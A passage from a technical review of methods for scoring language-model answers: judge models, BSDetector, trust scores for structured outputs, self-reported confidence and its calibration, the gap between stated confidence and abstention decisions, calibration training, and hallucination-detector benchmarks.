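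Judges do not reliably overrule a wrong reference. Krumdick and colleagues gave judges references that people had edited to be wrong. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' agreement with the analysts fell from 0.46 with no reference to 0.21 with a wrong one. The judges occasionally overruled the wrong reference, but much more often they marked correct answers as wrong.

### BSDetector

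Sampling agreement misses errors that a model repeats across samples, and a judge model can miss errors on questions that are hard for it. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from Any Language Model and Enhancing Their Trustworthiness* (Chen and Mueller, 2023) introduced BSDetector, which combines the two methods so that one might catch errors the other misses. It needs neither training nor token probabilities from the answering model.

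1. The model answers the question at temperature 0. This is the answer to be scored.
2. The model answers five more times at temperature 1, with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning.
3. A small entailment model estimates the probability $p_i$ that each new answer contradicts the original. A program also records whether the two match exactly ($r_i = 1$) or not ($r_i = 0$). The similarity is $o_i = 0.8(1-p_i) + 0.2r_i$, and $O$ is the average over the five answers.
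4. The model states whether its original answer is correct, incorrect or "I am not sure", and a second prompt asks whether it is really sure. The replies count as 1, 0 and 0.5, and $S$ is their average.

The final score is

$$C = \beta O + (1-\beta)S$$

Chen and Mueller set $\beta$ to 0.7. With an agreement score of $O = 0.9$ and a self-assessment score of $S = 0.5$, the combined score is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. They write that $\beta$ should be larger the more one trusts the model's self-assessment, but in their formula a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to agreement and less to self-assessment.

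$S$ is close to a self-report, because the model rates its confidence in its own answer by choosing from worded options. Chen and Mueller chose these options because models asked for a number from 0 to 100 nearly always gave one above 90. With two questions, $S$ can take only five values. A score of 0.5 can mean that the model chose the unsure option both times, or that it first rated the answer correct and then incorrect.

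The weights also limit how well $S$ can catch a consistent error. If a model answers 1921 every time, $O$ is about 1, so $C$ is about 0.7 even if the model then rejects that answer twice. An answer with only moderate agreement ($O = 0.5$) that the model approves twice scores lower, at 0.65.

The next table shows AUROC for GPT-3.5 Turbo on two sets of math word problems (GSM8K and SVAMP), a set of commonsense questions (CSQA) and TriviaQA.

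| | Sampling agreement, simpler version | Self-assessment ($S$) | BSDetector without the reasoning prompt | BSDetector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.660 | 0.831 | 0.837 | 0.951 |
| SVAMP | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.882 | 0.927 |
| CSQA | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.665 | 0.769 |
| TriviaQA | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.792 | 0.817 |

The combination beat each of its parts on all four sets. On GSM8K, however, nearly all the improvement over self-assessment came from the reasoning prompt. The original answers, from an ordinary prompt, were right only 47% of the time. Answers with step-by-step reasoning were probably better, so $O$ partly measures whether a weak answer agrees with stronger ones. A model that already reasons before its first answer would probably benefit less.

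BSDetector, which needs seven extra calls per answer, can also score a judge's grades. Chen and Mueller had GPT-4 grade an older model's TriviaQA answers without a reference, and 83.67% of the grades were right. But a judge that passed every answer would have been right about 70% of the time, because that is the share of the older model's answers that were correct. Having a person review the grades with the lowest BSDetector scores corrected more mistakes than having a person review a random selection.

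### Trust scores for forms

Cleanlab, the company where Chen and Mueller developed BSDetector, sells a successor called the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM). TLM combines a model's assessment of an answer, agreement among sampled answers, and probability-based measures. It can score answers from any language model.

*Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) extends this work to *structured outputs*, in which a model fills in a form with named fields. The paper's example is an invoice for $1,530.00 dated 12 February 2024. The model gets the vendor and currency right but enters the amount as 1530.50 and the date as 31 February.

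One wrong field can make a whole form unusable. When GPT-5 extracted personal details from documents, 97.9% of the fields were right but only 46% of the forms were entirely right. Goh and Mueller's method, CONSTRUCT, therefore scores both the form and each field. It calls a judge model five times, using three kinds of prompt. The first asks for a grade for the whole form, the second for a grade for each field, and the third for a list of suspicious fields followed by an overall grade. Fields on that list get 0.1 and the others get 0.9.

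To turn $n$ field scores $S_i$ into a score for the form, CONSTRUCT uses the harmonic mean:

$$S_{\text{doc}} = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/S_i}$$

The final field scores for the invoice are 0.99, 0.03, 0.16 and 0.98. Their ordinary average is 0.54, which makes the form look half acceptable, but their harmonic mean is 0.10. CONSTRUCT averages such values with the judge's grades for the whole form, which gives the invoice an overall score of 0.18.

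CONSTRUCT sends differently worded requests to one judge and, unlike BSDetector, never asks the answering model to try again. In Goh and Mueller's tests on four datasets, its scores for whole forms had a higher AUROC than scores from a single judge call, whichever of the five models had filled in the forms. It also beat average token probability wherever that was available. The judge was always GPT-4.1-mini, even for forms that GPT-5 had filled in. A weaker judge can work here because the source document is in the prompt, so the judge has to compare texts instead of recalling facts.

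### Comparing the checkers

*Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana and Mueller, 2025) compares TLM, a plain judge, HHEM, Lynx and Prometheus 2 on six sets of questions with documents. Prometheus 2 is a judge trained to match human ratings on a five-point scale. TLM and the plain judge both used GPT-4o-mini, so the comparison between them is fair. The table shows which methods had the highest AUROC.

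| Dataset | Subject | Best detectors of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| FinQA | Hard questions on financial reports | TLM and the plain judge |
| FinanceBench | Simpler questions on company filings | TLM and the plain judge |
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic on Wikipedia passages | TLM, then the plain judge |
| CovidQA | Research on Covid-19 | TLM, then Prometheus 2 and the plain judge |
| PubmedQA | Medical abstracts | Prometheus 2 and TLM |
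| ELI5 | Simple explanations of complicated topics | Prometheus 2 and TLM, neither very accurate |

Cleanlab, which sells TLM, ran this study, and TLM came first. Mueller works at Cleanlab, which published the study on its blog and keeps the code in its own repository. TLM also came first in an earlier Cleanlab benchmark by Goh and colleagues, but that benchmark used four of the same six datasets, so it is hardly a separate confirmation. Both studies left out HaluEval and RAGTruth because Cleanlab found many labelling errors in them. That may be a good reason, but outside researchers would need to check it and repeat the comparison.

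The test also puts HHEM at a disadvantage because Sardana and Mueller count every incorrect answer as a hallucination, while HHEM measures only consistency with the document. If a model copies the right figures from a financial report but subtracts them in the wrong order, HHEM may not detect the reasoning error. Lynx's training data included four of the six datasets, so its average covers only FinQA and ELI5 and isn't comparable with the other averages.

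The plain judge beat HHEM and Prometheus 2 on FinQA, FinanceBench and DROP, using a small, inexpensive model with the document in the prompt. Its results are the least affected by Cleanlab's commercial interest, since Cleanlab had no reason to make it look good.

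## What self-reported confidence measures

A model can state its confidence in the same reply as its answer, so self-reports don't need the extra calls that judge models and BSDetector require. But the number depends heavily on how the user asks, and what it measures is not obvious.

### Ways of asking

The table shows four ways to ask a model how confident it is about the bridge.

| Way of asking | Possible reply | Score |
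|---|---|---|
| One number | 1901, 90% | 0.9 |
| One of five verbal classes | 1901, high | 0.7 |
| Several candidates with probabilities | 1901: 0.6, 1911: 0.3, 1921: 0.1 | 0.6 for 1901 |
| A separate question after the answer | Almost certain | 0.95 |

Someone has to choose a number for each verbal class. Yang and colleagues used five classes from "very low" to "very high" and scored them 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The reply "Almost certain" comes from a ten-class scale on which each class covers a tenth of the range and is scored at the midpoint of that tenth.

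Yang and colleagues compared 17 prompts on 11 models from 2024. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, asking for the probability that the answer is correct, instead of a "confidence score", helped most. Adding solved examples or asking for several guesses made these models' reports much less reliable. The larger models benefited from the same additions, and their best prompt asked for a probability, described what it should take into account and gave five examples. This prompt reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to about 7 percentage points.

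Differences in prompt wording may also explain why two earlier papers disagreed about whether self-reports are well calibrated. Yang and colleagues ran a basic prompt from each paper on the same models, and one prompt produced better calibrated reports than the other.

No prompt eliminated overconfidence. Average accuracy ranged from about 50% to 90% across the question sets, but average confidence stayed high on all of them. Larger models were better calibrated mainly because they answered more questions correctly, not because they reported less confidence.

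A model's confidence ratings of the same answers can be unrelated when it gives them in two different formats. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had Gemma 3 27B rate its answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, once with ten verbal classes and once with a number from 0 to 100. The rank correlation between the two ratings was 0.03. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it was 0.51.

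Neither format was consistently better. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.087 with classes and 0.318 with numbers. On SimpleQA, Qwen 3 235B did better with numbers (0.176) than with classes (0.268).

### Why the same numbers keep appearing

Models asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 use very little of the scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found that the three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of the replies from six models. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model used only eight confidence values for the whole set, and more than half of its reports were exactly 95%.

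Self-reported confidence partly reflects which numbers a language model generates most readily, whatever the question. Dai and Wang found that models still tended to give round numbers when the scale had an irregular range. Ratings from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than ratings from 0 to 100, after adjusting for how well the models did on the task.

When many answers share the same confidence value, there are fewer cut-offs to choose from. In the film-review test, a system that withheld the least confident 23.6% of Qwen's labels had an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. The next available cut-off withholds 39.7% of the labels, so an operator who needed 98% accuracy would have to withhold at least that many.

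They can also distort comparisons between methods. Merdjanovska and colleagues measured the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, which plots accuracy as the system withholds more answers. Many researchers join the points on this curve with straight lines, as if the system could choose any cut-off between them. Drawn this way, the curve for the share of four samples that agree had an area of 0.808, the best of five methods. Its area fell to 0.683, the worst of the five, when the curve was drawn in steps that show only the cut-offs that exist.

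### Reading the probabilities of the digits

A report of 95% hides how close the model came to writing a different number. Merdjanovska and colleagues recover this information by averaging over the digits the model could have written. If $x_1$ is the tens digit and $x_2$ the units digit, the confidence in per cent is

$$C = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \, P(x_1 = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \, P(x_2 = d)$$

Suppose a model reports 95% confidence in two answers, and both times the units digit is 5 with probability 1. For the first answer, the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.95 and 8 with probability 0.05, so the score is 85.5 + 4 + 5 = 94.5. For the second, the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.6 and 7 with probability 0.4, so the score is 54 + 28 + 5 = 87, which is 7.5 points lower.

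The formula is an approximation because the probabilities of the units digit depend on the tens digit before it, and an API normally returns them only for the tens digit that the model wrote. The error should usually be small, since the tens digit affects the total much more than the units digit does.

On the film reviews, the method produced 630 distinct scores instead of eight, and the operator could reach 98% accuracy by withholding 28.1% of the labels instead of 39.7%. Over four classification sets, it ranked answers only slightly better, with AUROC rising from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE barely changed (0.235 and 0.234). Asking for the two most likely labels with probabilities gave a higher AUROC, 0.689, and needed only the model's text output.

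The method also needs token probabilities, so it can't help users of models that return only text, who depend most on self-reports.

### When the model forms its judgement

There are two accounts of what self-reported confidence measures. On the correctness account, the model estimates the probability that its answer is right and reports that estimate. On the commitment account, the report mainly reflects whether the model would still give the answer if it could withhold it.

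The best support for the correctness account comes from experiments on models' activations. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B a question, its earlier answer and then a request to rate its confidence. They tested whether the model evaluates the answer before it reaches the request or only at that point.

The model processes text from left to right, so its activations at one token can't depend on later tokens. The prompt had a line break immediately after the answer. If the activations there determine the confidence report, the model must have evaluated the answer before it reached the request. Kumaran and colleagues tested this in several ways:

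- They found a direction in the activations that distinguishes high-confidence from low-confidence trials. Adding it at the line break raised the reported confidence, and subtracting it lowered the confidence. The same change one token later had no effect.
- They replaced the answer's tokens with average activations, and the reported confidence dropped to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought some of it back.
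- They copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one. The reported confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying from another high-confidence trial didn't have this effect.
- They blocked the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its rating, from reading the question and answer. This changed the rating in about 10% of trials, no more than a control did. With a shorter prompt, blocking it from reading the line break changed about 21%.

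Together, these results are good evidence that the model evaluates its answer as soon as the answer is complete and retrieves the result when asked for a rating. The line break mattered at earlier layers than the final token did, which fits this sequence. Kumaran and colleagues found the same role for the line break in Qwen 2.5 7B, and most of their tests gave similar results for Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

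The stored evaluation is also more than a summary of the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's reported confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Changing the activations just before the answer, which produce its first token, did not affect the reported confidence.

None of this shows that the evaluation is accurate. On trivia questions, Gemma's reports had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log probability of the answer's tokens. A model's evaluation can use information that the token probabilities lack and still be a less accurate measure of whether the answer is correct. The experiments show when the model forms its judgement and where it stores it, but not what the judgement is mainly about.

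### Commit or abstain

Kumaran, who also led the activation study, tested the commitment account with a design adapted from animal research. In those experiments, a rat chooses between two options and then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts again. Its willingness to wait shows how confident it is in its choice.

The version for language models has three steps:

1. The model answers a question.
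2. In a separate call, it sees the question and its answer and rates its confidence. The prompt doesn't mention that it will later have a chance to withhold the answer.
3. In another call, it sees the question and answer again and decides whether to commit, which would show the answer to a user, or abstain, which would replace it with "I don't know". The user is fictitious.

Each confidence score can now predict two things, whether the answer is correct and whether the model abstains. Kumaran defines the *decision–truth gap* as

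$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

An AUROC of 0.60 for correctness and 0.75 for abstention gives a gap of 0.15. A positive gap means the score predicts the model's later abstention better than it predicts the answer's correctness.

Kumaran tested four models that answer without a chain of reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. Each answered questions from MMLU-Pro and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, for eight combinations of model and question set. For comparison, he computed a calibrated token probability, which is the model's probability for its chosen option, adjusted with a temperature fitted on separate marked questions.

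| | Token probability | Verbal class | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for correctness | 0.62 to 0.80 | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.51 to 0.68 |
| Decision–truth gap | −0.06 to 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.26 | −0.05 to 0.25 |
| Median gap | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The median for numbers leaves out Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, because it gave a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers.

Self-reports predicted abstention much better than correctness, while token probabilities predicted both about equally well. Predicting abstention would still be useful if the models abstained mainly on wrong answers, but they often didn't. On SimpleQA, Gemma 4 withheld 16.9% of its wrong answers and 14.1% of its right ones. GPT-4o withheld 84.6% of its wrong answers, but also 65.1% of its right ones.

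The standard prompt for the decision included a warning to be cautious, which might have produced this pattern. Removing the warning cut GPT-4o's abstentions on SimpleQA from 72% to 35% of its answers, but the gaps for self-reports remained positive in nearly every combination.

### Could a simple threshold produce the gap?

A positive gap doesn't by itself refute the correctness account. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in 100 answers, 90 of which are right, and 60% in another 100, 60 of which are right. Its reports are perfectly calibrated. It then withholds every answer below 70%.

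The reports predict abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The 150 right and 50 wrong answers form 7,500 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 3,600 pairs and ties in 3,300. Ties count as half, so the AUROC for correctness is (3,600 + 1,650) / 7,500 = 0.70. The two AUROCs differ by 0.30, even though these reports contain only information about correctness.

Kumaran answers this objection with a residual analysis. He fits a straight line that predicts the self-report from the calibrated token probability, then subtracts the prediction from the actual report. If the token probability captures most of the model's evidence about correctness, the remainder is the part of the report that this evidence doesn't explain. Kumaran argues that if the report were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither correctness nor abstention.

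For verbal classes, the remainder still predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.77. Its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. In several combinations it was clearly below 0.5, so a higher remainder went with more wrong answers. When Kumaran instead removed from the token probability whatever the self-report could predict, the rest still predicted correctness, with a median AUROC of 0.69.

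This shows that self-reports contain little information about the truth that token probabilities miss. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, because noise can affect the decision as well as the report. Suppose a model wrongly judges an answer to be correct because the wording is familiar. It will report high confidence and also commit to the answer. That error would remain after the subtraction and would predict abstention but not correctness, which is the pattern Kumaran found.

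The residual analysis shows that something unrelated to correctness influences both the reported confidence and the decision. It could be a separate readiness to commit, as Kumaran argues, or a mistaken estimate of correctness that the model uses for both. Kumaran partly allows for the second explanation, noting that a subjective estimate doesn't have to match the truth to count as confidence. Either explanation poses the same practical problem for someone who wants to know whether an answer is right.

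The activations in Gemma 4 are also consistent with this. Kumaran trained probes on the activations immediately after the answer, before the model saw any request to commit or abstain. The best probe for the later decision had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for correctness. Just before the answer options, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the information about the decision appeared after the question itself.

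A direction taken from these activations could also change the model's decision. Kumaran found the direction associated with high verbal confidence, removed the part it shared with high token probability, and applied the rest later, at the last token of the prompt that asks the model to commit or abstain. Pushing the model towards low confidence there made it abstain more often. This suggests that the evaluation Kumaran and colleagues had located after the answer influences decisions as well as reports. The probes show that it reflects those decisions much more clearly than it reflects the truth.

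### Reasoning models

Kumaran repeated the behavioural test on four models that reason before they answer: Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B in its thinking mode, Kimi K2 and GPT-oss-120B. He added two harder question sets, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. He gave the models their own reasoning again when they rated their confidence and when they decided whether to commit.

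The gap for verbal classes was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations, with a median of 0.16, so it was at least as large as in the models that didn't reason.

Token probabilities were no longer the better guide to correctness. Kumaran could compute them for seven combinations, and self-reports had the higher AUROC in four. For Qwen on MMLU-Pro, the AUROC was 0.70 for the self-report and 0.54 for the token probability. This fits Welch and colleagues' finding that an answer's probability becomes nearly useless once the model has stated the answer in its reasoning. Kumaran tried to avoid this problem by measuring the probability after 95% of the reasoning, or at the end if the model hadn't settled on an option by then.

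The residual analysis is weaker here for the same reason. If token probabilities contain little of the model's evidence about correctness, subtracting them leaves most of that evidence in the self-report. With both the right-or-wrong label and the token probability removed, the self-report typically kept about 87% of its power to predict abstention. But some of that remaining power could still come from graded evidence about correctness, which a right-or-wrong label can't capture. The gap is well established for reasoning models, but its explanation is less certain than for the other models.

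### Rewarding calibrated reports

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and learns to produce more of those that earn a high reward. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, the model has no incentive to report its confidence accurately. A remedy is to subtract a penalty for inaccurate confidence. With $z = 1$ for a right answer, $z = 0$ for a wrong one and $c$ for the reported confidence, the reward is

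$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

The average of $(c-z)^2$ over many answers is the *Brier score*, for which lower is better. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns −0.81, while the same answer with 0.2 earns −0.04. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

which is smallest when $c = p$. Reporting the true probability therefore earns the highest average reward.

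In practice, training can only reward reports that the model actually makes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that fewer than 5% of reports from three small models were below 0.5 before this training. They also prove that the incentive to use a value more often is proportional to how often the model already uses it:

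$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i (u_i - J)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the probability of reporting value $i$, $\eta_i$ is the internal score that determines this probability, $u_i$ is the expected reward for the value, and $J$ is the average reward over all values. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model reports 0.95 with probability 0.999 and 0.5 with probability 0.001. The push towards 0.5 is then about 250 times weaker than if the model reported both values equally often.

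Their remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each response gets a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 responses that are right and its own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, the share is 0.4. Right responses then get a target of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2, so the average target is still 0.4.

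Wang and colleagues then select equal numbers of responses for each target value, because 61% of the original targets are exactly 0 or 1. They train the model to reproduce the target confidence for every selected response, but to reproduce the reasoning only for correct ones, so that it doesn't learn to imitate its mistakes.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. All training used mathematics problems. The familiar sets are also mathematics, while the unfamiliar ones cover general reasoning and factual questions. "Brier reward" refers to RLCR, an earlier method that uses the reward above.

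| Training | Familiar: AUROC | Familiar: ECE | Unfamiliar: AUROC | Unfamiliar: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.732 | 0.315 | 0.642 | 0.515 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| Brier reward | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then Brier reward | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

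The combination was best on every measure and didn't reduce accuracy. CalibSFT also improved the average calibration and ranking of four other reinforcement-learning methods.

The gains on unfamiliar questions were much smaller for ranking than for calibration. The combination reduced ECE from the original model's 0.469 to 0.182, but raised AUROC only from 0.657 to 0.713. CalibSFT alone nearly halved the calibration error on these questions but made the ranking worse. A model can reduce its calibration error by lowering its confidence overall, without getting better at recognizing its mistakes.

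The format still matters after training, when the reward for accurate confidence makes a finer scale useful. With the Brier reward alone, AUROC on the familiar sets was 0.736 when the model could report only "low", "medium" or "high", 0.790 with whole numbers from 0 to 9, and 0.818 with probabilities.

Kumaran suggests that ordinary training may cause the decision–truth gap, because it rewards confidence reports that suit the model's style and caution without tying them closely to correctness. This is speculation, but it could be tested by training a model with a Brier reward, which should shrink the gap if he is right.

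### Stated confidence in recent models

On some benchmarks, the self-reports of recent large models are fairly well calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, along with a human. The last column shows $a(1-a)$, the Brier score each model would get by always reporting its overall accuracy $a$.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant report |
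|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The first four models' confidence reports are clearly more informative than a constant. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have done just as well by giving the same number every time, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have done much better. Flash-Lite belongs to a newer generation than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer models don't always give better reports. The human had the lowest ECE.

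Calibration looks much worse on harder questions. *HLE-Verified* (2026), which checked and corrected the questions and answers in Humanity's Last Exam, reports a calibration error of 40 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 on the original version. Part of this error came from flaws in the exam, because a faulty reference answer can make a confident right answer look like overconfidence. After the corrections, the model's accuracy rose from 39.0% to 46.8% and its calibration error fell to 32 points. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45 to 36 points, and both models remained far too confident.

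Newer models still repeat high values. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked AI agents from six companies to rate their answers from 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 Sol placed almost all of its answers between 90 and 100, while Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely. The models routinely reported confidence of 90% or more but were right much less often than that.

Overconfident ratings can still help rank tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chances of resolving each of 100 conjectures in geometric analysis. The model substantially overestimated how many it could resolve, but its estimates were still useful for choosing which to try. These estimates were forecasts about future work rather than confidence in answers it had already given.

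## Trust scores and self-reports on the same answers

Three early studies compared self-reported confidence with trust scores, and each favoured a different method. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) favoured self-reports. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) favoured sampling agreement. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) favoured token confidence, especially on less common questions.

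### Why the early studies disagreed

Kim and Kang, who reviewed twelve comparisons of this kind, report that Tian and colleagues had no access to token probabilities. Tian and colleagues instead estimated the probability of an answer from how often it came up in ten samples, and found that self-reports were better calibrated than these frequencies. Xiong and colleagues used a similar score, based on how many of five samples agreed with the original answer, but theirs did better than self-reports. One difference is that Xiong and colleagues' prompt asked for a confidence rating along with the answer, while Tian and colleagues apparently sampled from the question alone.

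Ni and colleagues asked each model to add "certain" or "uncertain" to its answer. For the token score, they averaged the log probabilities of the answer's tokens and called the answer certain if the average was above a cut-off. They then counted how often each method labelled a right answer "certain" or a wrong one "uncertain".

The questions were chosen to vary in how common they were. Some were about who a celebrity's mother or father is, and others were about who that parent's child is. The second kind is harder because the parent is usually less famous. The last column of the table shows how often giving every answer the same verdict would have been correct, which is the larger of the shares of right and wrong answers.

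| Model and questions | Self-report matches | Token score matches | Constant verdict matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, search queries | 45% | 73% | 70% |
| Mistral 7B, search queries | 63% | 72% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, search queries | 53% | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, name the parent | 62% | 77% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, name a child | 68% | 88% | 87% |

The token score beat the self-report in every row, by 15 percentage points on the parent questions and 20 on the child questions. But on the child questions it called 93% of answers uncertain and did barely better than calling all of them uncertain. On the parent questions, it did 19 points better than giving every answer the same verdict. The wider lead on the rare child questions is therefore weak evidence of how well token probabilities detect errors there.

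The token score also had an advantage because of how its cut-off was chosen. Ni and colleagues picked the value that worked best on a fifth of the questions, whose answers they had already marked, and did not adjust the self-reports in this way. This doesn't explain the whole lead, because the token score generally correlated better with correctness even before they applied a cut-off.

### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

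OpenHalDet, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, removes many of these differences. It covers 17 datasets, including trivia, mathematics, summaries, computer code and software tool use. All 16 detectors score the same answers, and all the sampling methods use the same five extra responses. For the self-report, the model gets a separate prompt after answering, with instructions to act as a strict evaluator and give a number from 0 to 1.

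The table shows the AUROC of some detectors for the four main models, averaged over the datasets. Lexical similarity measures how much the wording of the samples overlaps.

| | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported confidence | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
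| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Perplexity | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| P(True) | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| SAPLMA (a probe) | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Self-reports did worst on Llama 3.2 3B, where their average AUROC was 0.580, compared with 0.679 to 0.693 for the three sampling methods that need only text. That gap almost disappeared on the Qwen models. On question answering alone, Qwen3 14B's self-reports had an AUROC of 0.644, higher than that of any sampling method. P(True), which also relies on the model's judgement of its own answer, had an AUROC of 0.739 on the same answers. Self-reports may therefore be weak largely because the model has to express that judgement as a number.

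Semantic entropy's poor results may be due partly to how Li and colleagues computed it. Their program weights each sample by its total probability, which favours short samples. If two long samples have log probabilities of −40 and −50, the first gets more than 99.99% of the weight, so the entropy is close to zero even if the samples differ in meaning. The *Nature* study of semantic entropy avoided this by averaging each sample's log probabilities over its tokens.

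Li and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B on seven of the datasets. The next table shows their average results on those seven datasets for three sizes of Llama. MIND is a probe they trained on answers marked right or wrong.

| Average AUROC, seven datasets | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported confidence | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
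| Lexical similarity | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| P(True) | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Perplexity | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| MIND | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The sampling methods beat self-reports on the smallest model (3B), but on the largest (70B), self-reports beat every sampling method on five of the seven datasets. The three models come from different Llama releases, so size may not be the only cause of this reversal. Even so, a result from a 3B model is a poor guide to whether self-reports are worth using with a much larger one.

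Sampling methods might regain their lead with a better measure of agreement between samples. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang et al., 2026) compared 21 methods on models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. Deg and EigV, which measure agreement using the similarity between every pair of samples, did best overall. OpenHalDet includes neither method.

Self-reports also take much less compute than sampling. On Llama 3.2 3B, each self-report took one extra call and about three tokens, while the five samples took about 224 tokens. For 100 answers, self-reports took about 11 seconds and sampling took more than seven minutes. Perplexity took under five seconds, but it requires token probabilities.

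### A missing half of the scale

None of OpenHalDet's AUROCs is below 0.5, which is suspicious in a benchmark with so many weak results. A useless score should fall below 0.5 about half the time by chance. The likely explanation is in the appendices, where Li and colleagues describe fixing the direction of each score on the full test set. If they did this for every result, an AUROC of 0.45 became 0.55:

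$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{reported}} = \max(\text{AUROC},\; 1 - \text{AUROC})$$

This matters most for small test sets. Llama 3.2 3B's test set from HumanEval, a collection of programming problems, has only 33 answers. Nearly all the published AUROCs are multiples of 1/230, which fits 10 answers of one kind and 23 of the other (10 × 23 = 230 pairs). With so few answers, a random score would get a reported AUROC of about 0.59 on average. On TriviaQA, with 1,964 answers, the average would be about 0.51.

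The rule can also hide a serious failure. If a model reports higher confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones, reversing the score makes its self-reports look mildly useful. A user without marked answers wouldn't know to reverse the score. Self-reports with an AUROC just above 0.5, such as 0.503 for Llama 3.2 3B on tool use, may therefore be no better than chance, or slightly worse.

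The benchmark has other limits. Its labels come from GPT-4o-mini, and all the models tested have open weights. Li and colleagues also used only one prompt for self-reports, although the prompt's wording can change their quality considerably. Training on 60% of each dataset gave the probes a further advantage.

### Changing only the measurement

Two researchers can use the same answers and labels and still disagree about which score is better. Kim and Kang showed this on 20 combinations of five open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four question sets. Each model answered a question and stated a probability in the same reply. Kim and Kang kept the answer, the stated probability and the right-or-wrong label fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they computed its token score.

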